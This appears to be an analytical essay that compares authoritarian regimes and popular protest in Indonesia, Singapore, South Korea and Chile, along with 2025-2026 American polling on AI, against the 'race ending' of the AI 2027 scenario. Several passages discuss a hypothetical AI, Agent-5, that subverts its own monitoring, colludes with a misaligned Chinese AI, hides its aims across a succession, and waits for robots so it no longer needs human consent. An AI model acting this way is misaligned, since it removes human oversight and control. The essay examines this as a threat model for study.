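He then presided over a remarkable economic recovery. According to the *Project on Environmental Scarcities, State Capacity, & Civil Violence*, economic growth averaged more than 6% a year from 1968 to 1993, and the share of Indonesians in absolute poverty fell from 60% to about 14%. Grenville (2004), in *The IMF and the Indonesian Crisis*, puts growth over the three decades before the crisis at 7% a year, enough to make an economy more than seven times larger. Life expectancy rose from roughly 50 years to about 65. Suharto called himself the "Father of Development", and many poor families had some reason to accept the title.

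In *Authoritarian elections, state capacity, and performance legitimacy*, Mietzner argues that Suharto gradually relied less on coercion and more on patronage, rewarding useful people with jobs, contracts and licences. This prolonged his rule while the economy flourished but left him exposed to the world economy. But coercion continued, partly funded by oil revenue as in the Gulf, and soldiers were still killing and abducting dissidents in the 1990s.

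Suharto's party, Golkar, won about 74% of the vote in May 1997, two months before the crisis began. Only three parties could compete, and officials pressed civil servants to support Golkar. Schiller, who studied that election, argues that such results mean little unless we know how the state obtained them. We therefore cannot tell from the vote how many Indonesians would have freely chosen Suharto.

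### The family's money and who asked about it

Indonesians knew that the Suhartos were enriching themselves but had few details. People nicknamed the president's wife "Madam Tien Percent" in the 1970s, and by the early 1980s they commonly complained that the family received special favours. TIME later described where the money came from. From 1978, state banks had to give 2.5% of their profits to each of two foundations under Suharto's control. Two small companies in which his sons held stakes handled oil for Pertamina, the state oil company, and took a commission of 30 to 35 cents a barrel. At 500,000 barrels a day, this comes to between $55 million and $64 million a year. A former mines minister told the magazine that Pertamina could have exported the oil without them.

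Several people tried to expose this kind of dealing while the economy was growing:

- The journalist Mochtar Lubis published reports on corruption at Pertamina from 1969 in his newspaper, *Indonesia Raya*. The government closed the paper in 1974.
- In 1986 the *Sydney Morning Herald* compared the family's fortune to that of Ferdinand Marcos, the deposed Philippine president. Indonesia responded by restricting Australian journalists.
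- In 1994 the government shut the news magazine *Tempo* and two other publications after reports of a dispute over the price of second-hand warships.
- The sociologist George Aditjondro went to Australia in 1995 and investigated the family's businesses from there.

These people asked questions despite the country's prosperity. The government kept most Indonesians from reading the answers, and it is impossible to know how many would have cared.

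Foreigners provide clearer evidence, because they had much less to fear from Suharto's police. The International Monetary Fund reviewed Indonesia's economy regularly before the crisis. Its Independent Evaluation Office later found that the fund's staff had noticed the "rent-earning opportunities for the well-connected" but had not adequately recognised the extent of the weaknesses caused by cronyism and corruption. The staff were free to be blunt and had professional reasons to look, yet they still underestimated the problem, which suggests that fast growth can dull scrutiny even without intimidation.

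Foreign investors are a less innocent example, because they knew how the system worked and were making money from it. They put more than $130 billion into Indonesia between 1988 and 1996, and many took a Suharto child as a partner because the connection was useful. Sources close to the family told TIME that some investors paid up to $50,000 to meet Suharto's eldest daughter, Siti Hardiyanti Rukmana. Grenville notes that corruption was a longstanding problem, but that investors "belatedly" saw it as important once the crisis had begun.

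### From July 1997 to May 1998

Thailand devalued its currency in July 1997, and investors began to sell the Indonesian rupiah, which then traded at about 2,400 to the dollar. Indonesia's central bank widened the rupiah's trading band on 11 July and stopped defending the currency in mid-August. By early September a dollar cost more than 3,000 rupiah, and the government postponed $13 billion of construction projects.

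Many Indonesian companies had borrowed in dollars but earned rupiah. A company that owed $1 million needed 2.4 billion rupiah to repay it in July 1997 and 17 billion at the rupiah's low point the following January. Most of these companies could not survive this, and their failures ruined the banks that had also lent to them.

In October the government negotiated a loan of about $10 billion from the IMF, with more from other lenders. As a condition of the loan, it closed 16 banks at the start of November. The president's family publicly challenged the decision, and one of his sons in effect reopened his closed bank by moving its assets to another bank he had acquired. The government also revived a power project involving Tutut. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded that such reversals undermined public confidence in the rescue. By the end of November, runs on private banks were widespread.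 The family's privileges, which had been easy to ignore during the boom, were now making the crisis worse.

Suharto, who was 76, fell ill in early December and withdrew to his home. His economic ministers lost access to him, but his relatives did not. On 6 January 1998 he announced a budget that investors considered unrealistic, and within five days the rupiah fell past 10,000 to the dollar. On 10 January the opposition leader Megawati Sukarnoputri urged Suharto not to seek another term (Balowski 1998, *Chronology of a crisis*). On 15 January he signed a new agreement with the IMF to dismantle monopolies held by his family and friends. A week later the rupiah fell to 17,000.

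Prices rose sharply in January and February, and crowds looted shops owned by ethnic Chinese Indonesians. Soldiers abducted opposition activists, some of whom never returned. Students were demonstrating on campuses by March, but on March 10 a compliant assembly unanimously gave Suharto a seventh term. His new cabinet included Tutut as social minister. The student protests grew through April but remained mostly peaceful.

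On 4 May the government raised fuel prices by up to 71%, according to Fox News' *Chronology of Indonesian crisis* (2015). Riots broke out in Medan. On 12 May security forces shot dead four students at Trisakti University in Jakarta, and over the next three days rioters burned and looted large parts of the capital. More than 1,000 people died, many of them trapped in burning shopping centres. Attackers targeted ethnic Chinese families and raped many women.

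Students occupied the parliament building on 18 May 1998. Smith recounts in *Why did the military and political elites--Suharto's longstanding allies--finally abandon him?* that Golkar's leaders announced the same day that they would force Suharto to resign, although the head of the armed forces still backed him. He resigned on 21 May. The economy shrank by 13.1% that year, and consumer prices rose by 78%.

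A crash of this size did not make Suharto's fall inevitable. Malaysia's economy shrank by about 7% in 1998, and its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, also faced accusations of favouring business friends. He blamed foreign speculators, jailed his popular deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, and stayed in office until 2003. Suharto faced a deeper slump, was in poor health and had no agreed successor, and his allies had reason to think about their own futures. People protested because of the hardship, but he resigned only after Golkar had deserted him.

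### What people asked after the crash

After the crash, people had questions about the family's money that only someone with access to official records could answer. Shortly after Suharto resigned, Attorney General Soedjono Atmonegoro examined the books of the four largest foundations. He found that one of them, Supersemar, had spent 84% of its funds on unauthorised purposes, including loans to companies owned by Suharto's children and friends. He reported this to the new president, B. J. Habibie, in June 1998. Habibie dismissed him five hours later but gave a different reason. Pertamina cancelled many contracts with family companies and said this saved $99 million a year.

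Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, estimated the family's gains at more than $30 billion just after the resignation. After a four-month investigation, TIME estimated in 1999 that the family still held about $15 billion. Suharto denied having money abroad and sued the magazine. Indonesia's supreme court ruled for him in 2007, then reversed its decision in 2009. Prosecutors charged him with corruption in 2000, but the judges dropped the case because of his health, and no court ever determined how much he took.

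Indonesians had been asking for decades whether Suharto's family was corrupt. After he resigned in May 1998, they could also ask how much the family had taken, through which accounts and with whose signature. The fall in income could not reveal these details, but it helped remove Suharto, who controlled the files. Even then, his successor was slow to act.

The killings of 1965–66 received far less attention. No Indonesian court has ever tried anyone for organising them, and no president formally expressed regret for them until Joko Widodo did in 2023. If growth had mainly kept Indonesians quiet, its collapse should have led them to discuss the killings too. Fear explains the silence better, because the army remained powerful after 1998 and many families had learned never to mention the killings.

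Indonesia at Melbourne observes that the lively press of the democratic era has said little in recent years about the Suharto family's wealth. Prabowo Subianto, Suharto's former son-in-law, became president in 2024, and his government declared Suharto a national hero the next year. When the rupiah passed 17,000 to the dollar again in May 2026, The Jakarta Post's *1998 redux* (2026) described a sense of déjà vu. But the rupiah had taken years to drift to that level, whereas in 1998 it got there in six months.

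### Singapore's elections in good years and bad

Singapore also grew by about 7% a year for decades under a single party, the People's Action Party (PAP), which took office in 1959 and still governs. Guriev and Treisman call Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, a pioneer of rule by reputation. They counted words in the speeches of 18 leaders, from Stalin to Obama, and found that Lee talked about economic performance more insistently than any of the others.

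Lee relied on coercion as well as reputation. Early in his rule he detained more than 100 political prisoners. Later he preferred quieter methods, such as placing newspapers under cooperative boards and suing journalists who offended him. Opposition politicians also lost defamation suits to PAP leaders, and some went bankrupt, which disqualified them from parliament. These measures were far milder than the Indonesian massacres, but they discouraged people from speaking out or standing for election.

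Singapore's elections still provide useful evidence, because the vote count is honest and the opposition can win seats.

| Election | Economy | PAP share of votes | PAP seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2001 | Shrank about 1% in 2001 | 75.3% | 82 of 84 |
| May 2011 | Grew 14.5% in 2010 | 60.1% | 81 of 87 |
| September 2015 | Grew about 3% in 2015 | 69.9% | 83 of 89 |
| July 2020 | Shrank about 4% in 2020 | 61.2% | 83 of 93 |
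| May 2025 | Grew about 4% in 2024 | 65.6% | 87 of 97 |

Across these five elections, the PAP won its largest share of the vote, 75.3%, during the recession of 2001 and its smallest in 2011, after the fastest growth in the country's history. The 2001 election came less than two months after the attacks of 11 September, and voters seem to have wanted experienced leaders in a frightening time. The opposition also contested fewer than half of the seats, so the 75.3% covers only part of the country. In 2011 voters were angry about expensive flats, crowded trains and rapid immigration, all of which the boom had made worse. Five elections are too few to establish a rule, but they do not suggest that Singaporeans simply reward growth.

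Singapore's government responded to the 2011 election result by building more flats, slowing immigration and cutting ministers' salaries. Its vote recovered in 2015. Elections let people complain without overthrowing the government. In *Popular Support for Authoritarian Rule*, Inkinen and Thyen argue that nominally democratic institutions can help an authoritarian regime make up for the legitimacy it loses when the economy does badly. Golkar's victories could hardly have done this for Suharto, since few Indonesians believed the party could lose.

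### A minister goes to prison

In July 2023 Singapore's Corrupt Practices Investigation Bureau arrested the transport minister, S. Iswaran. While investigating another case, its officers had found records of a flight he took on the private jet of Ong Beng Seng, a property tycoon who helped bring Formula 1 racing to Singapore. Prosecutors accused Iswaran of accepting gifts, including race tickets and theatre seats, from businessmen with whom he had official dealings. The gifts were worth about S$400,000. He resigned in January 2024 and pleaded guilty that September to obtaining valuable items as a public servant and to obstructing justice. The judge sentenced him to twelve months in prison, more than the six or seven that prosecutors had requested.

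The PAP's vote rose by more than four points at the election seven months later. The party had prosecuted one of its own and he had been punished, so voters were not excusing unpunished wrongdoing. They may even have given the party credit for the prosecution. They also had a new prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and were worried about new American tariffs.

The case shows that a long-ruling party can investigate itself, but it is weaker evidence about public scrutiny, because government investigators found the gifts before any journalist or opposition politician did. The bureau reports to the prime minister, and Singapore's elected president can authorise an inquiry that the prime minister refuses, so the arrangement depends on the country's leaders being willing to investigate.

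### Why Singapore's rulers lasted

Suharto and Singapore's PAP both delivered decades of growth, so growth cannot explain why only the PAP stayed in power. But Singapore's economy shrank by only about 2% in 1998 and has never suffered a slump as deep as Indonesia's, so nobody knows how its voters would react to one.

Clean administration helps explain why the slumps were so different. Singapore had better-supervised banks and large reserves, and no ruling family blocked bank closures to protect its own investments. Honest government may therefore have protected the PAP mostly by keeping recessions short and mild. It also meant that people who lost money in 1998 had no obvious theft to blame for their losses. Singapore was also easier to govern because it was a rich city of about four million people, while Indonesia had about 200 million spread over thousands of islands.

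Housing gives the PAP a different kind of support. About four in five residents live in flats built by the state, and most own them on long leases. Families with much of their wealth in these flats have reason to avoid political upheaval. At the 1997 election the government also openly promised faster renovation to districts that voted for it. But the party lost votes over housing in 2011, much as Alaskans punished the governor who cut their dividend.

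Limits on the press and the opposition probably matter more for the PAP's dominance than for its popularity. They make it hard for a rival party to recruit candidates and get publicity. The electoral system, in which most voters choose a team of candidates for a large district, turns about 60–65% of the vote into around 90% of the seats. Suharto restricted his opponents more severely and still fell, so these limits alone cannot explain why the PAP has stayed in power.

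The most convincing explanation is clean administration, supported by mild recessions and by elections that let voters get policies changed. Restrictions played a secondary role, and their effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the stories that Singapore's newspapers chose not to pursue.

Guriev and Treisman expect even successful growth to threaten such rulers eventually, because it increases the number of educated people, who are expensive to bribe or censor. South Korea democratized in 1987, as the theory would predict, but Singapore has long been rich and well educated without doing so. At best, then, the theory doesn't predict when growth will have this effect.

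### A ruler that could prevent the crash

In the race ending of AI 2027, the economy never crashes. Agent-5 helps manage it and has good reason to keep it growing. The public would therefore be less likely to lose its good opinion of the people and systems in charge because of a collapse like the one in 1997.

Agent-5 also differs from the rulers in Guriev and Treisman's theory because it really is competent. Their dictators try to appear competent and public-spirited, and a slump can expose the incompetent ones. People could correctly infer from rising living standards that Agent-5 is good at its job, but not what it wants. The theory also assumes an informed elite that knows the truth and might reveal it, as the safety researchers do in October 2027. By mid-2028 Agent-5 has subverted the system that monitors it, and no informed humans remain for it to bribe or censor.

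Indonesia also had outside lenders who could demand changes that its own citizens could not. The closest equivalent in the race ending is China, but its AI is misaligned too and makes a deal with Agent-5.

A crash would not necessarily have saved people. Indonesians already suspected the Suhartos, and the crisis strengthened that existing complaint. But citizens who trusted Agent-5 might respond to a crisis by relying on it more, as Singaporeans turned to the PAP in 2001. Agent-5 also needs much less luck than Suharto, who avoided a collapse for thirty years. It has to avoid one for only about two years, until it has enough robots to do without human consent.

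## South Korea in 1987 and Chile in 2019

Suharto fell after a crash, so his case doesn't show what people do during a boom. In June 1987 South Korea's economy had grown by more than 10% in 1986 and was on course to do so again, prices were stable, and exports had just begun to exceed imports. Crowds still filled the streets for nearly three weeks to demand an end to military rule, and the government gave in. In October 2019 Chileans protested on a similar scale in one of the richest countries in Latin America.

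### A student's death in Seoul

General Chun Doo-hwan took power in South Korea through a coup in December 1979. The following May his soldiers put down an uprising in Gwangju, killing well over a hundred people. His government censored the press and influenced the electoral college that chose the president.

On 14 January 1987, police in Seoul questioned Park Jong-chul, a 21-year-old university student, about where a fellow activist was hiding, and forced his head under water until he suffocated. That evening two officers asked Choi Hwan, a senior prosecutor, to let them cremate the body that night, claiming the family had agreed. Yeh recounts in *Would Park Jong-chul welcome this reform?* that Choi doubted any parents would ask for their son's ashes rather than his body, so he told the officers to come back the next day. In the meantime, newspaper reporter Shin Sung-ho broke the story,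 and prosecutors obtained a warrant for an autopsy.

The police said that Park had died of shock when an officer struck a desk. The doctor who had tried to revive him and relatives who had seen his wounds publicly contradicted this. Within a week officials admitted that police had tortured him. Police arrested two officers, and Time's *South Korea* reports that Chun dismissed the national police chief and the home minister.

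But this confession was part of a cover-up. Three more officers had taken part in the torture, and senior police had arranged for two men to take the blame. Ahn Yu, the security chief at the detention centre where the two were awaiting trial, found out and told a jailed journalist, Lee Bu-young. Lee wrote it down, and a guard named Han Jae-dong smuggled the notes out. Ahn and Han did not speak publicly about their roles for about 25 years, according to *Informants talk about Park's death for 1st time* (Kim, 2012). On 18 May, a Catholic priest, Kim Seung-hoon, revealed the cover-up at a memorial mass in Seoul for the dead of Gwangju. Gwangju News' *The 1987 June Democratic Struggle* credits this revelation with setting off nationwide protests.

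People in a booming economy therefore pursued a wrong that the state was hiding, and kept pursuing it after the government offered a partial confession and two culprits. This is strong evidence against the idea that prosperity makes a public inattentive. Still, only a few people uncovered the facts, and most of them had special access to a body, a prison or a newspaper. Choi also had legal authority, because the police needed a prosecutor's approval. Yeh argues that if Choi had signed, the evidence might have been lost for good. Yeh also fears that a legal change due to take effect in October 2026 will make such cover-ups easier by ending prosecutors' power to direct police investigations.

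Nobody in the race ending is in a position like Choi's, because Agent-5 has subverted its own monitoring and has not yet harmed anyone in a way a doctor or relative could see.

### Who marched, and what they won

Chun's single term was due to end in early 1988, and the opposition wanted voters to choose his successor directly. On 13 April 1987 he suspended talks on changing the constitution until after the Seoul Olympics, more than a year away. In May the newspaper *Hankook Ilbo* published a survey of middle-class South Koreans, in which 85.7% preferred to protect human rights even if that meant less economic growth.

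Such an answer is easy to give, but many of these people soon took real risks. On 9 June, a police tear gas grenade fatally injured another student, Lee Han-yeol. The next day, as the ruling party nominated Chun's friend Roh Tae-woo for president, protesters rallied in 18 cities against both the cover-up and the constitution. Students had been protesting for years, but now so many office workers joined them that people spoke of a "necktie brigade". Others threw rolls of toilet paper from office windows in support, and drivers honked. By some estimates, 1.5 million people protested on 18 June and more than a million on 26 June.

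On 19 June Chun ordered the army to prepare to intervene, then withdrew the order within hours. He feared a second Gwangju, the United States had warned him against using troops, and violence would have endangered the Olympics. On 29 June Roh promised direct elections, the release of political prisoners and greater press freedom.

Roh then won the presidency in December with about 36% of the vote, because two opposition leaders split most of the rest. The strong economy had not stopped people from demanding an election, but it may also have won the ruling party some votes once there was one.

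### Thirty pesos in Santiago

Chile had also ended a dictatorship during a boom. The economy grew by about 7% in 1988, and that October 56% of voters rejected General Augusto Pinochet's bid for eight more years in power. He left office in 1990. Over the next three decades, elected governments kept most of his market-based economic system, and average incomes more than doubled. The share of Chileans in poverty fell from more than a third to less than a tenth.

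On 6 October 2019 the government raised the peak fare on the Santiago metro by 30 pesos, or about four US cents, to 830 pesos. A person commuting twice a day for 22 days a month would pay 1,320 pesos more, less than half a per cent of the monthly minimum wage of 301,000 pesos. But fares were already hard for poor workers to pay, and the same commute now cost 36,520 pesos a month, about 12% of that wage.

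Secondary school students began jumping the turnstiles in groups, even though their own discounted fare had not gone up. On 18 October rioters set fire to stations across Santiago. President Sebastián Piñera declared a state of emergency and put soldiers on the streets. The next day he suspended the fare increase, but the protests kept growing. On 25 October about 1.2 million people marched in Santiago, a city of roughly seven million. No party organised the march, which was the largest demonstration in modern Chilean history.

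By then the fare was a minor issue. Protesters wanted higher wages and pensions, better public hospitals and schools, Piñera's resignation, and a replacement for the constitution that Pinochet had introduced in 1980. A popular slogan was "It's not 30 pesos, it's 30 years", referring to the years since democracy returned. On 15 November most parties in Congress agreed to hold a referendum on a new constitution. In 2020, 78% of voters voted for one, but voters rejected a left-wing draft in 2022 and a conservative one in 2023.

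Chile is weaker evidence about the race ending than South Korea, for two reasons. Chileans protested mostly about conditions they could see, so their protests show that a fairly rich public can be angry, but not that it will search for hidden wrongdoing. Chile was also no longer booming. Its growth had averaged about 5% a year from 2010 to 2013, when copper prices were high, but only about 2% after that.

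Two earlier waves of Chilean protest are better evidence about booms. On 30 May 2006, some 790,000 students joined strikes and marches for better education while the price of copper was near a record. One slogan that year was that copper was sky-high and education was on the floor. In 2011, when the economy grew by about 6%, students occupied schools and marched for months against profit-making in education. The government's wealth gave these students an extra reason to protest, because the government could no longer claim that it lacked the money.

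### Improving conditions and sudden reversals

These protests would not have surprised Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French political thinker. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856) he observed that France had been growing richer in the years before 1789, and that the revolution was strongest around Paris, where life had improved most. He argued that a bad government is in most danger when it starts to reform, because people put up with a hardship while it seems unavoidable but find it unbearable once they can imagine escaping it.

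South Korea fits Tocqueville's explanation well. From late 1983 Chun let expelled students return to their universities and lifted bans on some politicians, and in 1985 a real opposition party did well in parliamentary elections. He then broke off the constitutional talks that people had come to count on. Chile fits more loosely, since its conditions had been improving for thirty years. But conditions were also improving in all the years when Chileans and South Koreans did not revolt, so the explanation covers why people might revolt in good times but not when they will.

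Tocqueville also described the opposite danger in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), where he imagined citizens absorbed in private pleasures while a mild, protective government takes over managing their lives. That is a fair description of 2029 in the race ending. He thought comfort could make people either restless or passive, so citing him does not settle the question.

In the 1960s, the sociologist James C. Davies offered a more exact account of when revolutions happen. He argued that they are most likely when a long period of rising expectations and satisfaction gives way to a short, sharp reversal. People's expectations keep climbing while what they get falls, and the gap becomes intolerable. He called this pattern the J-curve because a graph of satisfaction looks like a tipped-over J.

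Suharto's fall fits the J-curve closely, but the other two cases do not. South Korea had no economic reversal in 1987, and Chile had had five years of slow growth but no slump. A defender of the J-curve could answer that South Koreans suffered a political reversal on 13 April, when Chun took away a reform they were expecting. This is plausible, and Davies's wording allows it because he refers to expectations and satisfactions in general. But nearly every uprising follows some disappointment, so the theory predicts much less if any disappointment counts. Critics of such theories also point out that frustration is much more common than revolution. They think people's ability to organise and the state's cohesion matter more than how people feel.

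### Waiting for one's turn

Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, explain how a public can turn against its rulers without any reversal. People tolerate the gains of others as long as they expect a turn of their own. Hirschman, who wrote the main text, compared this to a traffic jam in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When one lane starts to move, drivers in the other feel better because they expect to move soon. He called this initial pleasure the "tunnel effect". If their own lane stays stuck, they begin to suspect cheating, and some will cross the line illegally.

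An invented example shows how this tolerance can run out. A worker sees her neighbours move into jobs that pay $50 a week more than hers. Her envy lowers her happiness as much as losing $7 a week would. But she is 80% confident that such jobs are open to people like her, and if they are, she has a 60% chance of getting one each year. She values next year's money half as much as today's. Her hope is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × $50 × 0.5, or $12 a week, which outweighs her envy. Each year without a better job lowers her confidence by Bayes' rule.

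| Years without a better job | Confidence that the jobs are open to her | Value of hope | Hope minus envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | $12.00 | +$5.00 |
| 1 | 62% | $9.20 | +$2.20 |
| 2 | 39% | $5.90 | −$1.10 |
| 3 | 20% | $3.10 | −$3.90 |

She has gone from pleased to resentful even though her pay has never fallen and her neighbours have done nothing new. Hirschman stresses that rulers may get no warning of this change, because the calm of the early years makes them complacent about a tolerance that is only temporary. Piñera, for example, called Chile an "oasis" in a troubled region ten days before the metro stations burned.

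Hirschman and Rothschild's evidence for the hopeful stage includes a 1961 survey of people in the slums of Rio de Janeiro. Nearly half said their situation had got worse over the previous five years, and another three in ten said it had hardly changed. Yet most thought industrial growth had benefited people like them, mainly because it had created jobs for friends and other Brazilians. This shows that hope can survive without personal gains, but a single survey cannot show the later turn to anger. In a critical review of the later literature, Durongkaveroj (2018) treats the tunnel effect as an account of how tolerance changes among people whom growth leaves behind.

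According to Hirschman, people also need to believe that the other lane is moving for fair reasons. If they put success down to luck, they can hope to be lucky next, but if they put it down to favouritism, they resent it from the start. In the years before 2019, Chileans had learned that toilet paper manufacturers had fixed prices for about a decade. A court had also sentenced two prominent businessmen to ethics classes, with no prison time, for offences connected with illegal campaign funding. Many young people had borrowed heavily for degrees that did not lead to the jobs they expected. The tunnel effect probably fits Chile best of the explanations here, although measured income inequality had been falling slowly since about 2000, which counts against it. The fall may have been too slow for people to notice.

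The tunnel effect explains South Korea less well, since university students and office workers were among the people rising fastest. It fits factory workers better. They had worked very long hours for low pay during the boom, and they took part in more than 3,000 labour disputes in 1987, most of them after Roh's concession. Hirschman has a separate argument that applies to the office workers, which is that people whose incomes rise but who face barriers elsewhere may become hostile to the social order because they feel their success is incomplete. A Seoul bank clerk in 1987 could afford a flat and perhaps a car but had no direct vote for president.

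### Security and the demand for a voice

Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel go further, arguing that prosperity itself produces the demand for political rights. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they use surveys from many countries to show that people who worry about survival put order and income first, while those who take survival for granted care more about choosing how to live and having a say in decisions. These values form mostly in youth, so a society's values change slowly as one generation replaces another.

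The students who marched in Seoul were born in the 1960s and grew up as the country grew richer. Many of their parents remembered the Korean War and going hungry. The *Hankook Ilbo* survey is also what Inglehart and Welzel would expect, though it covered only the middle class and did not ask the same people twice. The evidence from Chile is mixed. Many protesters were too young to remember Pinochet, and the call for a new constitution was a demand for a say in decisions. But they also marched about pensions, wages and hospitals, which are matters of security, and people who already felt secure would have had less reason to do so.

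If Inglehart and Welzel are right, comfort would have the opposite effect from the one in the race ending. A guaranteed income and cures for most diseases would remove the usual reasons for putting survival first, so citizens should insist more on having a say. There would be little time for a new generation to grow up before 2030, but the United States would not need one, because most Americans alive in 2028 will have grown up in a rich country. They would also be long used to complaining about their government and have more free time than any public before them.

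### Growth helps the ruler, wealth helps his opponents

Scholars have long disagreed about whether getting richer makes countries democratic. *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover* (Treisman 2014) suggests that fast growth helps a sitting ruler stay in power, while a higher level of income makes democracy more likely, but mainly after he leaves. The effect of income takes about 10 to 20 years to show clearly. A dictator who promotes growth to protect himself may therefore make his country more likely to become democratic once he is gone.

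Spain is Treisman's main example. Income per person quadrupled under Francisco Franco, whose regime stayed repressive until he died in 1975. Within a few years Spain was among the most democratic countries in the world. Treisman lists 21 dictators under whom income per person passed $6,000 in 1990 prices. In 16 cases, the country became more democratic in the decade after the ruler left. The average gain was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 points for undemocratic countries in general.

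These averages could mislead, because pressure for democracy might itself drive rulers out. Treisman therefore looked at 100 cases in which a dictator died of natural causes in office, since the timing of such deaths rarely depends on politics. Ten years later, countries with an income of $10,000 per person had gained 0.19 more on a democracy scale from 0 to 1 than countries with $1,000 per person. In decades when no leader left, income made no difference. Even a severe recession did not lead to reform if the ruler stayed in power.

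He thinks much of this comes from which rulers last. Dictators willing to reform tend to introduce democracy or lose power early, so those who stay in office for long are mostly good at blocking change. About 58% of undemocratic leaders in their first year in office have a college degree, compared with 36% of those in their thirtieth. Treisman (2020) later added economic crises and military defeats to the events that can trigger the delayed effect of development.

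South Korea fits Treisman's argument about dictators fairly well. It opened up within ten years of the assassination of its previous dictator, Park Chung-hee, and the largest protests began on the day Chun Doo-hwan's party chose his successor. But people did not wait for Chun to leave office. Pinochet's Chile was an exception too, since most of its move to democracy came in his last years. The argument doesn't apply to Chile in 2019, which was already a democracy, and Piñera served out his term despite the protests.

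The race ending offers no comparable opening. The AI that advises successive human officials does not age, retire or need to prepare an heir who has his own ideas. The one succession during the boom, from Agent-5 to Consensus-1, leaves the AI's hidden aims intact, a continuity that dictators have often tried and failed to arrange.

### Decades of pressure and thirty months of boom

South Korea had been growing quickly for about 25 years by 1987, and Chile had been a democracy with rising incomes for nearly 30 by 2019. The boom in the race ending lasts about 30 months, from the start of 2028 to the middle of 2030. That is too short by itself for the changes Treisman describes, or for the slow replacement of generations on which Inglehart and Welzel rely. It is about long enough for people to lose patience if they see others getting ahead while they stay where they are. But most people in the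 race ending don't have to wait, because money and medicine reach them almost at once. They would have less reason than Chileans did to be angry about exclusion, even if investors were gaining much faster than everyone else.

Protest itself can move much faster. In South Korea, 166 days passed between Park's death and Roh's promise of direct elections, and in Chile, 40 days passed between the metro fare increase and the agreement to hold a referendum. Thirty months would be ample for a country that already had experienced organisers, independent newspapers and citizens used to making demands. South Korea had spent decades acquiring these, and the United States has them before the story begins. The short boom would therefore give Agent-5 little protection if the public learned what Agent-5 was doing.

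## American opinion of AI during the boom of 2025 and 2026

South Koreans and Chileans protested after decades of rising incomes. The American AI boom is only a few years old, but pollsters have followed it closely, and voters could react to it in the November 2026 national election. Americans' views can partly test how AI 2027 portrays the public, at least in the early part of the story, before anyone receives a basic income or new medicines arrive every week.

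### Widespread dislike, low priority

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll that Ipsos conducted for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October 2026. Of 2,545 adults, 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. The net score of −15 is milder than the −35% that the scenario gives OpenBrain in July 2027, though the poll asked about AI in general and the scenario's figure is for a single company. Critics felt more strongly than supporters, with 17% calling AI extremely bad for society and only 2% calling it extremely good. Republicans were almost evenly divided.

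Few Americans trust AI companies. In December 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress published a poll of 2,257 likely voters, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted the companies to give safety enough priority. Demand Progress wants stricter rules, so its wording may have encouraged distrust, but CBS News (2026) found something similar among 2,064 adults in May. Large majorities said companies promote AI because they want power and want to replace workers. Smaller majorities said the companies want to make scientific and medical advances, so some people must have given both kinds of answer.

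Americans fear for jobs in general more than for their own. In the Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. But in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports for Gallup that only 27% of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated. According to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 77% of registered voters said in May that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In October, two-thirds of adults, including 54% of Republicans, told Ipsos that the government was doing too little. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in an October poll by the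 Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

In the race ending, officials press on largely because they fear China. Real voters seem to find that reason less persuasive. Slightly fewer than half of the people in the AP-NORC poll considered competition with China highly important. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that when voters had to choose in December 2025, about 80% preferred careful development and about 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. More people agree with the argument when they don't have to choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China.

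Almost no Americans name AI as the country's top problem. Every month Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and people answer in their own words. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 30% mentioned the government or poor leadership, 13% mentioned inflation, and 1% mentioned the advancement of computers and technology, the category closest to AI. In the scenario, the figure for AI reaches 20% in October 2027, so real opinion would have to change very fast to match it.

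Despite this low priority, a third of the Ipsos sample saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. It is easy to call a risk high when an interviewer reads out a list, but some people may also think that worrying is pointless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver in the Los Angeles Times article, brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Someone who thinks this way may fail to look for hidden wrongdoing even if they are neither comfortable nor trusting.

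### Share prices, cures and useful software

The stock market has made many investors richer, but few Americans seem to feel they are living in a boom. Gallup reports that economic confidence is at its weakest since 2022. In September, 31% of Americans named an economic problem as the country's most important one, mostly the cost of living or the economy in general.

Worry about AI has grown at the same time. In December 2025, 63% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about it, seven points more than two years earlier. They were also twice as likely to expect AI to increase income inequality as to reduce it.

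Hope for medical progress has had a clearer effect. In the September poll by CBS News, people were optimistic about medical discoveries but still thought AI would create more problems than it solved. Very few wanted to stop it completely, and most preferred to slow it down. CBS attributes this partly to hopes for medical and scientific breakthroughs and partly to the wish to compete with other countries. The prospect of cures therefore seems to reduce how much people want AI restrained, though most still want some restraint. These are mostly hopes, however. Nobody has interviewed similar people before and after an AI-made cure reached them, as researchers did with bed nets in Tanzania.

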